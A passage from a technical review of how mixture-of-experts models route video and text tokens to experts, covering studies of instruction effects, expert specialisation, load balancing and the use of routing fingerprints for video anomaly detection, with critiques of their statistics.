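| VideoRouter | Visual tokens per frame | Which frames a trained classifier marked as relevant |
| TimeExpert | Experts per token, partly by token type | For generated timestamps, the computation used to write them |

### Changing the instruction but not the video

None of the papers on these designs measures how much the question changes the choice of experts on the same video. The closest experiment is in video editing. *VideoEditor-MoE* (Cao, Long and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that edits a clip according to written instructions, such as to turn a car blue and replace the sky with a sunset. The model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until the edited video remains.

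The model does not process the video from left to right. In each block, a cross-attention step lets video tokens draw on the instruction, so the instruction can affect the routing of any frame. Cao and colleagues analysed a version with 14 expert layers. In each layer, every token uses three of seven feed-forward experts, and a separate router selects three of seven experts inside the attention step.

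They ran the model on each video twice, once with the full instruction and once with an empty one, using the same random noise both times. The model had also been trained with empty instructions, in about 10% of examples. For each layer, they calculated the share of all selections that went to each expert. They compared these shares between the two conditions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 bits for identical shares and 1 bit for shares with no overlap.

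They repeated the comparison with two noise levels instead of two instructions, and also compared different videos with each other.

| What changed | Feed-forward experts | Attention experts |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction, full or empty | 0.0054 | 0.001 |
| Noise level, low or high | 0.0479 | 0.010 |
| Video | 0.0503 | 0.009 |

For the feed-forward experts, changing either the noise level or the video had nearly nine times the effect of removing the instruction. Each video kept its own instruction, so the comparison between videos also includes some effect of the text. But removing an instruction entirely has so little effect that most of the difference probably comes from the videos.

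The divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the experts' shares, so it exaggerates the gap between the effects of the noise level and the instruction on selections. Suppose that only two of the seven experts change their shares and that both shares are close to the average of 14.3%. The instruction's divergence of 0.0054 then means that about 4.6% of all selections move from one expert to the other, compared with about 13.5% for the noise level's divergence of 0.0479. Measured by the share of selections that move, the noise level has about three times the effect of the instruction.

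Cao and colleagues say the numbers for the attention experts are smaller partly because the router selects these experts before the cross-attention step in the same block. This can only be part of the reason, because from the second expert layer onwards the tokens already carry information about the instruction from earlier blocks.

Routing in the same model can also follow an object. In one layer, the routing weights for a feed-forward expert stay high on a moving person and drop at the place the person has left. The expert responds to the person's white cap, skin and dark top, which Cao and colleagues take to mean that it tracks the object and not just a colour. They do not show the same frames with a different instruction, so the example does not establish whether the expert follows the subject of the instruction or responds to people in any video.

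The paired test can also miss changes within a video, because the shares cover the whole video. If an instruction moved 100 tokens in one frame from Expert 1 to Expert 2, and 100 tokens in another frame from Expert 2 to Expert 1, the divergence would be zero. Cao and colleagues suggest that instructions do cause such local changes while the totals stay stable. Calculating the divergence for each frame would show whether the changes are concentrated in the frames relevant to the instruction. It would not show extra computation on those frames, because the model's top-k routing fixes the number of experts per token.

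## What decides which experts a token is sent to?

When every token uses the same number of experts, as in that video-editing model, the routing records of two frames can differ only in which experts ran and how they were weighted. The router scores the experts using only the token's vector, but that vector combines the patch's content, its position and information from earlier tokens, so the factor that decided the choice cannot be identified from the scores alone. Researchers have proposed several answers, and each implies a different reading of a video's routing record.

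### Experts that respond to meaning

The most intuitive answer is that experts specialise in kinds of content. *MoE-ViE* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by showing which patches each expert received in layer 20 of its largest model. The experts are in the vision encoder instead of the language model, with 32 per layer, one of which processes every patch. In a photograph of a dog, Expert 11 mainly received the ears, and Expert 18 the eyes and nose. In a photograph of a meal, Expert 17 received the plate and Expert 19 the food. Expert 29 received the background in both photographs.

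Two photographs cannot show whether these experts respond to body parts or to simpler features, because a dog's ears share a texture and an outline, and its eyes and nose are all dark and round. A token's relevance to a question does not affect which experts it is sent to, because encoders of this kind process a video frame by frame without access to the question.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how evenly each layer spreads its patches over the experts. In the last layers, photographs of flowers had a routing entropy of 2.30, which corresponds to about 10 equally used experts. The more varied photographs in ImageNetV2 had an entropy of 3.21, or about 25 experts. In the first layers, the two sets were much closer, at about 25 and 28 experts. A video about one narrow subject may therefore use few distinct experts in deep layers, even if every frame receives the same amount of computation.

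Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*, looked for specialisation inside language models, using Qwen3-VL, Kimi-VL and Gemma 4. Some experts in these models run almost only on image tokens. To find out what organises the image tokens, they found the nearest neighbours of each patch's vector and counted how many had the same label, using three kinds of label: the dataset the image came from, the patch's average colour, and its position in the image. In Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL, neighbours matched best by dataset. Text tokens matched best by part of speech.

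Average colour is a weak control, since microscope slides and satellite photographs also differ in texture, contrast and scale. Marsili and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on a single dataset, TinyImageNet, using 100 images from each of 200 object classes. For each class, they listed the experts that ran on at least a few patches in at least 60% of the images, then compared the lists for all 19,900 pairs of classes.

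Classes with related meanings shared more experts. The correlation between distance in meaning and expert overlap was −0.38, so meaning accounts for about 14% of the variation between pairs. In middle layers, the overlap for several related pairs was more than three standard deviations above the average. Some pairs with unusually high overlap look quite different, such as jellyfish and sea slugs, or tabby cats and golden retrievers. Low-level features may still contribute, because cats and dogs both have fur and the two sea animals both appear in water.

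Their method ExpertLens labels experts without any example images. Each expert has its own row of numbers, w, in the router's matrix. ExpertLens multiplies this row by the matrix U that the model uses to turn its final vectors into scores for words:

z = U · w

The result gives each word a score for that expert. ExpertLens labels the expert as medical if a language model classifies at least nine of the ten highest-scoring words as related to medicine. In layer 18 of Qwen3-VL, this produced 23 medical, 44 mathematical and 34 remote-sensing experts. Marsili and colleagues then ran six datasets through the model, and the images most strongly activated the experts with the matching label. This is better evidence than a picture of selected patches, because the labels came from the weights alone and the activations might not have matched them. It shows a preference for a domain, but an expert labelled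 medical may also process many tokens unrelated to medicine.

In text, words with several meanings allow a cleaner test, because the word stays the same while its meaning changes. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, used 1,000 pairs of sentences that contain the same word, with either the same or a different meaning. They asked each model to define the word in its context and counted the experts that the two runs had in common. To compare models with different numbers of experts, they converted this count into a score:

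score = (observed − expected) / (maximum − expected)

Here "expected" is the average overlap between two random selections. DeepSeek-R1 selects eight of 256 routed experts, so the expected overlap is 8 × 8 / 256 = 0.25 experts. If two tokens share four experts, the score is (4 − 0.25) / (8 − 0.25) = 0.48.

The overlap was higher when the word had the same meaning, in DeepSeek-R1 and in two versions of the smaller Mixtral model. The difference was largest in DeepSeek-R1 and grew in the middle layers of all three models. Olson and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1's larger pool of experts or its training could explain the stronger effect. Sentences that use a word in the same sense may also have similar topics, so routing could follow the surrounding words rather than the sense itself.

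If experts respond to meaning, the experts that ran on a painting should run again when it reappears, even if the lighting or camera angle has changed.

### Similar vectors use similar experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick explain routing without assuming that each expert specialises in a subject. The router only multiplies each token's vector by a matrix, so tokens with similar vectors must get similar scores. Any specialisation then comes from how the rest of the model arranges those vectors.

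Their Proposition 1 states this as a limit on how far the scores of two tokens can differ. Let hᵢ and hⱼ be the tokens' vectors and P the router's matrix. Let Π be the operation that keeps only the few directions in which the tokens' vectors are largest overall, and I the operation that keeps everything. Then

‖Phᵢ − Phⱼ‖ ≤ ‖PΠ‖ · ‖Π(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖ + ‖P(I − Π)(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖

The left side is the distance between the two tokens' logits. The first term on the right multiplies the router's greatest sensitivity to the main directions by the distance between the tokens along them. The last term covers the remaining directions and is small if the main directions contain nearly all of the data. The proof splits the difference between the vectors into these two parts and applies the triangle inequality.

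Suppose the router's sensitivity is 2, two patches are 0.1 apart along the main directions, and the last term is zero. Their logit vectors can then be at most 0.2 apart. The gap between the eighth and ninth experts' logits changes most when one falls and the other rises by the same amount, so it can change by at most 0.2 × √2 ≈ 0.28. If the eighth expert's logit exceeds the ninth's by more than 0.28 for the first patch, both patches use the same eight experts.

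Tokens with similar logits don't always have similar vectors. If the router puts no weight on the third number of a vector, the tokens (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 5) get identical logits although they are far apart. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick plotted pairs of tokens in the middle layers of five models. Pairs with similar vectors always had similar logits, but pairs with different vectors had logits ranging from similar to very different. In their abstract, they call similar vectors "both necessary and sufficient" for similar expert usage, but these plots support only the claim that they are sufficient. Two video frames whose tokens go to the same experts may therefore still show different things.

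The geometric account is compatible with the findings on meaning. If images from one domain have neighbouring vectors, as in the comparison by Marsili and colleagues, a linear router will tend to send them to the same experts. Researchers disagree about how closely the arrangement of vectors matches human categories, and Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick present evidence that the match is often poor.

One study ran solutions to 30 competition math problems, written by 60 AI models, through three mixture-of-experts models. For each text, it found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of the selections. It compared these sets only within the same mixture-of-experts model, using Jaccard overlap, which is the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap was about 60% both for solutions to the same problem written by different models and for solutions to different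 problems written by the same model. If two sets are the same size, a 60% overlap means they share three quarters of their experts.

The overlap was much higher when both the author and the problem were the same. The problem therefore affects routing, but the author's writing style affects it about as much. In video, the camera, lighting and compression are the equivalents of writing style. Recordings of one event by different cameras might be routed as differently as recordings of two events by the same camera.

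### What load balancing does to shared content

Training adds another influence. Proposition 2 in the same paper describes each token's vector as a part μ that all tokens share and a part ξᵢ that is specific to the token:

hᵢ = μ + ξᵢ

If the router responded to μ by favouring certain experts, every token would move towards them and the load would be uneven. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove, for a simplified penalty and small logits, that a router that nearly minimises the imbalance must satisfy

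Pμ ≈ c · (1, 1, …, 1)

The part that the tokens share then adds the same constant c to every expert's logit, so it no longer affects routing. For example, adding 3 to the logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 gives 5.0, 4.0 and 3.5, which leaves the ranking and the softmax unchanged.

In gpt-oss-20b, an open language model trained with a penalty to balance expert use, the tokens' vectors became more alike in deeper layers. After layer 11, their routing scores did not become more alike, because the router gave little weight to the direction the vectors shared. The researchers did not see this in Trinity-Mini, which balances its experts without a penalty. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty, since the models also used different optimisers and Trinity-Mini's vectors did not become more alike with depth.

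"Shared" here means common to the tokens in a training batch. In a batch with thousands of unrelated videos, the shared part would be something common to most footage. In a small batch with a few long videos, it could include a particular room or camera view, so the router would learn to ignore different things from one batch to the next. The researchers suggest that this is why models balanced over small batches lose their specialisation.

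Two other findings concern prompt processing, the stage at which a model also processes video frames. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon used almost identical experts until the model began to write. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers raised the prediction error on prompts by less than 10%. ERNIE-4.5-21B, a non-reasoning model, showed no similar overlap. But in several models that normally used different experts for unrelated texts, repeating each text up to 12 times made their expert use converge.

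A long shot from a fixed camera resembles such a repeated input. If video tokens behave like text tokens here, the experts used on a static clip could become less specific to its content as the clip goes on. Nobody has reported testing this on video, though it would be easy to do by looping a short clip.

### A committee that serves every subject

The near-identical routing of unrelated texts fits a third account, in which the router gives most of its weight to the same few experts whatever the subject. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) call these experts a standing committee in *The Illusion of Specialization*. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, into nine domains such as mathematics, law and the humanities. For three language models, they averaged the weight the router gave each expert in each domain, then compared the top experts across domains.

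The Jaccard overlap between domains was about 0.87 in all three models. Committees of two to five experts held about 30% to 70% of the routing weight in the layers the paper lists. The highest share, 70.5%, belonged to four of the 64 routed experts in layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite. That model also has two shared experts for common work. Words such as "the", "in" and "which" repeatedly went to committee members, while technical terms went to many different experts depending on context.

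The method may exaggerate the committee's size and stability. By default, Wang, Xu and colleagues recorded the routing only at the last token of each question. If the questions follow a fixed format, that token may be the same in every domain, and the model is always preparing to answer with a letter. High overlap would then reflect the format and be weak evidence of how the model routes the tokens that carry the subject matter. Recording only the last token also explains how a committee can coexist with load balancing, which counts all tokens in a batch.

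The committee also depends on k, the number of experts per token. When k in OLMoE was reduced from eight to six, only 39% of the committee's members remained, and at four only 17% did. Part of this drop follows from the definition of the committee, since an expert must rank among the top k in most domains to qualify. Still, the result is a reason for caution with adaptive models, because the committee found for one expert count may not be the committee for another.

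Wang, Xu and colleagues tested whether the committee matters by blocking it in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. The share of correct answers fell from 39% to 12% when they blocked it in an early layer, 9% in a middle layer and 3% in a late layer, largely because the model often gave no answer. They did not compare this with blocking random experts, or equally busy experts outside the committee. The result therefore shows that the model depends on some of its most heavily weighted experts, but not that they matter because they serve every domain.

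The evidence for a small committee of experts that dominate everywhere is weaker for image tokens. Ge and colleagues found that image tokens in Qwen3-VL spread widely over the experts, which makes such a committee unlikely in that model. The narrower spread in Gemma 4 makes one more plausible. Expert 29 in *MoE-ViE* received the background in both photographs, so it might belong to such a committee, but two photographs are too few to tell.

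If the same group of experts dominated routing across a video, most of the routing weight would stay on them from one scene to the next. An analyst would have to exclude those experts first to see how routing varies with content.

### One expert with many unrelated subjects

*RouterInterp* keeps the idea that experts specialise but drops the assumption that each specialises in one topic. Data contains far more fine-grained topics than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle several. The paper's superposed specialisation hypothesis is that the topics each expert handles are mostly unrelated.

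It gives two reasons. First, topics that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference. Second, a small training batch may contain only a few broad subjects, and the load-balancing penalty spreads their tokens over all experts, so tokens about medicine cannot all go to one expert.

The test uses the features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from a token's vector. For each expert, the researchers took the 20 features that best predicted its selection, described each in words and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. The 20 features would all fall in one cluster if the expert had a single subject, and would spread over 16.6 clusters on average if assigned at random. They covered an average of 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, so an expert's features are more closely related than random ones but far from sharing a single subject. For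 example, one expert responded both to instructions for preparing C++ code and to herbs and spices.

*RouterInterp* then turns such features into a written explanation. For each of an expert's 45 most important features, it collects passages where the feature is active, including some where the router chose the expert and some where it did not. A language model uses both groups to describe when the expert runs. A second language model, given only this description, predicts whether the expert ran on the highlighted words in new passages. The expert ran in 15% of the passages.

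| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| List of the expert's most frequent words | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Description from passages where the expert's output is largest | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| *RouterInterp* | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The numbers are F1 scores. Always predicting that the expert ran would score 0.26. With one setting on gpt-oss-20b, about 47% of the positive predictions were right, and they covered 64% of the times the expert ran. Several features together explain routing better than a word list does, but they leave much of it unexplained. Both models process only text, so these scores do not show how well the method would describe an expert that runs on patches.

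The hypothesis could reconcile the reports of domain experts with the evidence against them. *RouterInterp* points out that an expert active on Spanish may also do other things. The same applies to an expert whose ten highest-scoring words in ExpertLens are medical. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) examined individual neurons within the experts of six models. When the researchers selected the top 1% of neurons as those linked to a domain, the 10% of experts with the most of these neurons contained between 53% and 84% of them. A domain can therefore be concentrated in a few experts even if each of those experts also serves several other domains.

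Because of superposition, two parts of a video that use the same expert don't necessarily share content. If Expert 40 runs on the painting and again on a dog ten seconds later, that doesn't mean the model detected something they have in common.

### Does it matter which expert runs?

Experts could be largely interchangeable if routing reflects only general similarity and each expert does many jobs. Tian, Xu and Li (2026) tested this in six open models in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*. For each expert, they found the 128 directions that best describe the token vectors it receives. These sets of directions overlapped heavily between experts. The median on the researchers' index was 0.97, where 1 means that the inputs to two different experts differ about as much as the inputs to a single expert differ from each other.

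The router was still selective. When Tian and colleagues replaced a token's experts with other, equally busy experts, the part of the vector not captured by the experts' directions grew by a median factor of 1.28, and it grew in all 18 layers they examined.

They also tested whether a token's experts complement each other, each capturing what the others miss. In three of the models, they compared one of a token's selected experts with the strongest expert the router had passed over, first alongside the token's actual higher-ranked experts and then alongside substitutes for them. Suppose the selected expert captures 10% of what the actual higher-ranked experts leave over and the passed-over expert captures 7%, while with substitutes the figures are 25% and 15%. The selected expert's lead is then 3 points with the actual experts and 10 points with substitutes. If the experts complemented each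 other, the lead would be larger with the actual experts. It was smaller in all 39 combinations of layer and rank, because much of what the chosen experts capture is the same. The paper calls this coherent overlap.

Extra experts can still be useful when their inputs overlap, because each one transforms its input differently. When the researchers started with the top expert and added the others in order of rank, the next expert improved the prediction of the next word in 24 of 39 cases, and the other 15 were inconclusive. The benefit shrank quickly in layer 16 of OLMoE, where the second expert reduced the prediction error by 0.0906 and the eighth by only 0.0030, about a thirtieth as much. A plot of expert counts counts every expert equally, even though a frame with 12 experts per token instead of eight may have gained little from the last four.

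Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, answer the sceptics more directly, because they changed the routing and observed the effect on the output. Their language models are small, with at most 84 million parameters, but have 1,024 experts in each of eight layers. Each expert responds to a single direction in the token's vector and adds a single direction back, so it can be labelled by the words it makes more likely. One expert in the last layer, for example, promotes "before", "after" and "prior".

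Routing in these models depends on context. The word "bank" used four experts after "muddy river" and four after "the central", with only one in common at the first step. The researchers then intervened in three ways:

- **Steering.** They pushed the routing towards an expert labelled as temporal. Over 44 prompts, the probability of temporal words rose by a median of 321%, and it rose for 98% of the prompts.
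- **Suppression.** Blocking one geographic expert lowered the probability of geographic words by 23%, and blocking one temporal expert lowered that of temporal words by 34%.
- **Rewriting.** Replacing the output direction of a geographic expert lowered the probability of geographic words by 46% and left unrelated prompts unchanged.

The suppression experiment has a weak control. Blocking randomly chosen experts changed nothing, but a random expert out of 1,024 was probably not running. Blocking a different expert that was running would be a fairer comparison. The rewriting experiment has less of this problem, since it changes the expert's output and checks which words are affected.

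These results are evidence against the claim that expert labels are only after-the-fact stories, because for some experts the label predicts how the output changes when someone intervenes on the expert. They do not refute the superposition account, since even in a design meant to give each expert one function, the researchers judged only about 15% of experts to be clear specialists and 65% to be moderately mixed. Ordinary linear routers also allowed steering. It is unknown whether full-sized experts in a video model can be controlled this way, and the researchers do not claim that they can.

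### Predictions for video frames

Gor, Dave and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on video in *Beyond Independent Optimization*. They measured the overlap between the experts that receive the most routing weight on neighbouring frames, using clips from the question set NExT-QA and two models, DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny and InternVL3.5-30B-A3B. As controls, they varied the frames' order and whether they came from one coherent clip. Both changes affected the overlap in the expected direction, so routing follows visual continuity at least to some extent. Natural differences in overlap between videos were not reliably associated with correct answers.

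In a second experiment, by Gor and colleagues, removing some of an image's tokens changed which experts the remaining tokens were sent to, although their own pixels were the same. A patch's experts therefore depend partly on its surroundings, so an object may change experts when it moves to a new setting. In the video-editing model from Cao and colleagues, an expert kept a high weight on a person who moved through the frame, but the scene around the person stayed the same.

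Stable routing can also come from training. *Video Generalized Category Discovery* (2026) describes a model that recognises actions and mixes its experts separately for each frame. Its training penalises inconsistent expert assignments across frames. In such a model, stable routing during a shot may reflect the penalty as much as the video's content.

Human categories are an unreliable guide to routing here too. Cao and colleagues found that routing in their model varied more with the individual video and the noise level than with the type of edit, such as removing an object or changing the style. They also built a version that assigns experts to five such types by design. It carried out 72% of the requested edits, against 84% for the smaller of the two models with learned routing, though the designs also differ in other ways.

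The table applies each account to four situations. It assumes top-k routing, and cells without a mark are untested.

| Account | Near-duplicate frames | Scene cut | Same object in a new scene | Relevant but visually plain frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Same experts (partly tested) | Experts change with the subject (partly tested) | The object's experts return (partly tested, on still images) | Experts for whatever the frame shows, such as a wall |
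| Geometry | Same experts, except where scores nearly tie (partly tested) | Experts change as much as the vectors do (partly tested) | Experts return only if the new surroundings leave the vectors similar | Same experts as other plain frames |
| Committee | Same experts (partly tested) | A small core stays and the others change | The core runs in both scenes, whatever the object | The core has most of the weight |
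| Superposition | Same experts (partly tested) | Many experts change, but some stay for unrelated reasons | Experts tied to the object's own features return | A mix of experts that no single subject describes |

The tests on neighbouring frames cannot distinguish between the four accounts, because all four predict the same result. The third column could distinguish between them. A researcher could film one painting in several rooms and several paintings in one room, then compare the experts used for the painting's patches alone. If routing depends on meaning, the same painting should be sent to the same experts in every room. If surroundings strongly influence the vectors, different paintings in one room should share more experts than one painting in different rooms.

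The last column matters most when using a routing record as a guide to relevance. Suppose the question is whether a man has left the room, and the frame that answers it shows an empty floor. Under all of the accounts, holding the answer would get that frame distinctive experts only if the question could influence the vectors of the floor's patches.

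## Can routing records tell events in a video apart?

An empty floor has little visual content that would lead a model to use distinctive experts. Fights, explosions and car crashes are easier cases because they look unlike most other footage. In *RoMod*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether routing can pick out such events. They built a detector, also called RoMod, from the routing record of a video-capable model, without changing the model's weights.

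Their task was video anomaly detection, which is finding the parts of a long video where something abnormal happens. Most of the analysis uses XD-Violence, a dataset of 4,754 videos from films and YouTube that Wu, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Not only Look, but also Listen*. The dataset covers abuse, car accidents, explosions, fighting, riots and shooting. The test set has 500 violent and 300 non-violent videos, and annotators marked where each violent event starts and ends.

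### The routing fingerprint

The model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, has 40 expert layers with 256 routed experts each. In each layer, every token uses eight of these and one shared expert, according to NVIDIA's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B* (2026).

Huang and colleagues cut each video into clips of 24 frames, about one second of film, and gave the model four evenly spaced frames from each clip. The model processed each clip separately with the same prompt. In the text before the frames, the researchers listed six groups of events, such as violent conflict, theft and traffic accidents, and asked whether any of them occurred. In the text after the frames, they asked for an answer that started with "Yes" or "No", followed by a category, a description and a confidence rating.

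The routing fingerprint of a clip records how often each expert ran on the text tokens after the frames. For expert e in layer l, its value is

r = (tokens after the frames that select expert e) / (all expert selections by those tokens in layer l)

If the closing text has 150 tokens, the router in each layer makes 150 × 8 = 1,200 expert selections. An expert selected for 30 of those tokens gets a value of 30 / 1,200 = 0.025. With 40 layers and 256 experts per layer, the fingerprint has 10,240 such values.

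The fingerprint therefore leaves out the frame tokens and counts only the text tokens after them. This closing text is the same for every clip, so its routing can differ between clips only because attention brings in information from the frames. The researchers discard the opening text because it comes before the frames and so cannot show such differences. Their appendix describes the routing compared between event types as "visual", which is not quite consistent with its only explicit definition of the fingerprint, a count over the tokens after the frames.

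Top-8 routing uses the same number of experts for every token, so the fingerprint shows only which experts ran, not how much computation a clip received. It also combines information from all four frames, so it cannot show which frames mattered. Because every clip comes with the same question, comparing clips cannot show how routing changes when the question does.

### One expert as an event detector

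The simplest test used a single expert's activation count, which is the number of tokens in a clip routed to that expert. This differs from the expert count, which is fixed here. The researchers ranked the test footage by activation count and compared the ranking with the annotations.

They scored the ranking by average precision. For each anomalous frame, they calculated what share of the frames ranked at least as high were anomalous, then averaged these shares. If the first and third of four ranked frames are anomalous, the shares are 1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 83%. A random ranking scores about the same as the share of anomalous frames in the data, which is 24.24% for XD-Violence. They also report AUC, the probability that a random anomalous frame scores higher than a random normal one, which is 50% on average for a random ranking.

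| Score used for the ranking | XD-Violence, average precision | XD-Violence, AUC | UCF-Crime, AUC | UBnormal, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 24.24% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The model's own answer | 71.37% | 85.62% | 74.95% | 58.27% |
| Activation count of one expert | 77.40% | 91.6% | 83.7% | 71.2% |
| Probe of hidden states | 82.87% | not given | not given | not given |
| Linear classifier on the whole fingerprint | 88.14% | 94.72% | 87.16% | 74.31% |

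The model's own answer here is a score for "Yes" or "No", taken at the last token of the prompt. The probe is a small classifier that uses the model's hidden states, which are the network's internal vectors for each token.

The best expert, number 199 in layer 26, ranks the footage better than the model's own answer does. This is partly because the model's answer is weak. With the same kind of prompt, the answers of another model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, reach 76.65%, less than a point below the expert. Other internal signals can also outperform a model's output. *HiProbe-VAD* (2025) found that hidden states in the middle layers of multimodal models separate normal from anomalous video better than the output layers do. In *Steering and Rectifying Latent Representation Manifolds in Frozen Multi-modal LLMs*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) found individual attention heads that do so too.

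Huang and colleagues tested whether the 20 best experts from XD-Violence transferred to two other collections: UCF-Crime, which contains real surveillance footage of crimes and accidents, and UBnormal, which contains computer-animated scenes. The UCF-Crime and UBnormal figures in the third row come from the best of these 20 experts on each collection. Both are well above the figures for the model's own answer.

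### The best of 10,240 pairs

Each of the 10,240 layer-expert pairs is a possible detector, and 77.40% is the score of the best one. The researchers describe no separate data for choosing it, and the score comes from the XD-Violence test set, so they appear to have chosen and scored the expert on the same videos. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this circular analysis and warns that it distorts the result, because the best expert's lead may be partly due to chance.

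A rough calculation shows how far chance alone could go. Suppose that no expert carries any information and that each test video counts as one independent observation. The AUC of an expert then varies around 50% with a standard error of

√((500 + 300 + 1) / (12 · 500 · 300)) ≈ 0.021

By chance alone, the best of 10,240 independent experts would score about 58%, nearly four standard errors above the average. The reported 91.6% is far higher, so selecting the best expert cannot have created the signal, although it may have raised the score. The expert's six-point lead in average precision over the model's own answer is less secure, because only the expert was picked from thousands of candidates.

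This problem affects the transfer results less, because they involve choosing among 20 experts instead of 10,240. The linear classifier avoids it by using all the values in the fingerprint. Huang and colleagues trained their classifiers with labels derived from 5% of the training videos, so the linear classifier's 88.14% is better evidence that routing contains information about events than the single expert's result is.

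The choice of experts also seems stable. In five runs with different samples of training videos, the lists of the 20 best experts had an average Jaccard overlap of 88.2%, or about 19 shared experts per pair of lists. However, all the samples came from the same collections, so any misleading cue in those collections could affect every list.

### Events or scenes

Such a cue could come from the setting or the camera. If violent videos were often dark, grainy or filmed in crowded streets, an expert that responds to grain or crowds would score well without detecting violence.

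Wu and colleagues anticipated this when they built XD-Violence, so they collected many non-violent videos with backgrounds like those of the violent ones. This makes the shortcut less useful but does not remove it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Metrics and Benchmarks of Video Anomaly Detection*, note that neither XD-Violence nor UCF-Crime has normal and abnormal videos of the same scene.

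They demonstrated this danger with a third collection by training a detector on places that were always normal or always abnormal. The detector's AUC was 94.55% on new places but fell to 16.35%, far below chance, on new videos of the training places with the roles reversed, so it had learned the places rather than the events. The single-expert test involves no such training, but choosing the best of 10,240 pairs could still favour an expert that responds to scenes.

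In *Auditing Frame-Level AUC in Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*, Abdulaziz and Bondarev (2026) examined how the usual scoring rewards such cues. Standard AUC mostly compares frames from different recordings. When they compared frames only within the same video of UCF-Crime, the AUC of one detector, VadCLIP, fell from 87.79% to 67.64%. Every detector they audited also responded to recording properties such as resolution and colour encoding in footage without anomalies. These responses rarely inflated the standard scores, except for those to colour encoding.

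The audit did not include RoMod, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that routing correlates with scene identity and recording conditions. To address this, their detector uses the fingerprint only to strengthen or weaken channels of the hidden state, so routing cannot serve as evidence on its own. Without the component that tracks changes over time, the detector reached 90.95% on XD-Violence. A classifier given the hidden state and the fingerprint side by side reached 88.63%, barely more than with the fingerprint alone.

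UBnormal provides the best evidence against a pure scene effect. It includes normal and abnormal videos of the same scenes, and its animated images look quite unlike films or surveillance footage. The AUC of 71.2% on UBnormal suggests that at least one expert responds to more than the look of XD-Violence. A more direct check would compare expert 199's activation counts before and during the event in each violent video, since the camera and setting often stay the same. This would need only the existing records and annotations.

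An expert that ignores the setting may still respond to familiar kinds of action rather than to abnormality. In *Is Video Anomaly Detection Misframed?*, Mumcu, Jones and colleagues (2026) argue that datasets like UCF-Crime reward recognizing such actions. A detector of fighting would flag a boxing match as well as a fight in the audience, though only the second is abnormal. One method they tested, LAVAD, had an AUC of 0.80 on UCF-Crime but only 0.56 on a street scene where the anomalies included jaywalking and illegal parking.

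The RoMod prompt lists the kinds of event to look for before the model receives the frames, so Expert 199 may be responding to violence, to a match with the listed events, or to the model being about to answer "Yes". The question-swap test would help to separate these explanations by replacing the opening question with one about the colour of the cars and keeping the closing text the same. If the expert still distinguished fights from calm scenes, it would be responding to the content of the video regardless of the question.

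### Differences between event types

Huang and colleagues also compared events by plotting how much more or less often than average each of the ten most discriminative experts ran in layers 20 to 39. On normal videos, these experts ran about as often as average or slightly less. They ran more often during explosions, mainly in layers 25 to 32, and during riots, mainly in layers 20 to 22. Traffic accidents produced sharp, isolated peaks in layers 21, 24, 35 and 39.

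Their significance tests used all 256 experts in the same layers. For each of the six event types, they averaged the routing of the anomalous clips, then calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each pair of averages. The mean was 0.048 nats, or about 0.07 bits out of a possible 1. The largest divergence, between explosions and fighting, was about 0.12 bits. The model therefore routes all six types to largely the same experts, in somewhat different proportions.

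To test whether the divergence could be due to chance, the researchers shuffled the type labels of the 23,582 anomalous clips 2,000 times. No shuffle produced a divergence as large as the real one, which gives p = 1/2,001, or about 0.0005. Separate tests for each pair of event types gave the same p-value.

Shuffling clips instead of videos is a weakness because clips from one video share actors, lighting and camera. Each violent test video has 47 anomalous clips on average. Abdulaziz and Bondarev point out that the effective sample size in such data is closer to the number of videos than to the number of frames.

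Suppose there are two explosion videos and two fight videos, each with 50 clips. Four videos can be split into two pairs in only three ways, so shuffling whole videos gives a p-value of 1/3 even if the two types separate perfectly. Shuffling the 200 clips instead puts clips from all four videos in both groups, so the shuffled groups are nearly alike. The real grouping then looks extreme even if the videos differ only in lighting. XD-Violence has hundreds of violent videos, so a test on whole videos might well confirm the differences, but the published p-values do not establish them.

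The tests also compare only anomalous clips with each other. They do not cover the difference between normal and anomalous clips, the choice of expert 199, or the effect of the question.

### Prediction without explanation

A router computes its scores from a token's vector, so information in the vector can easily show up in the routing record. *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Avinash, 2026) makes this argument for text. A simple classifier using the same kind of fingerprint could tell whether a prompt asked for code, mathematics, a story or a fact with 92.5% accuracy. The study did not intervene on the experts, so it doesn't show whether the model needs those routing differences to do the tasks.

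In a toy model, the vector contains a number f, which is 1 if a clip shows an explosion and 0 otherwise. Expert 3 runs on every clip and copies f into an answer channel. The model answers "Yes" if that channel exceeds 0.5. Expert 7 runs only when f = 1 and writes the colour of the smoke into another channel, which does not affect the answer.

| Blocked expert | Answer for the explosion clip | Answer for the calm clip |
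|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No |
| Expert 7 | Yes | No |
| Expert 3 | No | No |

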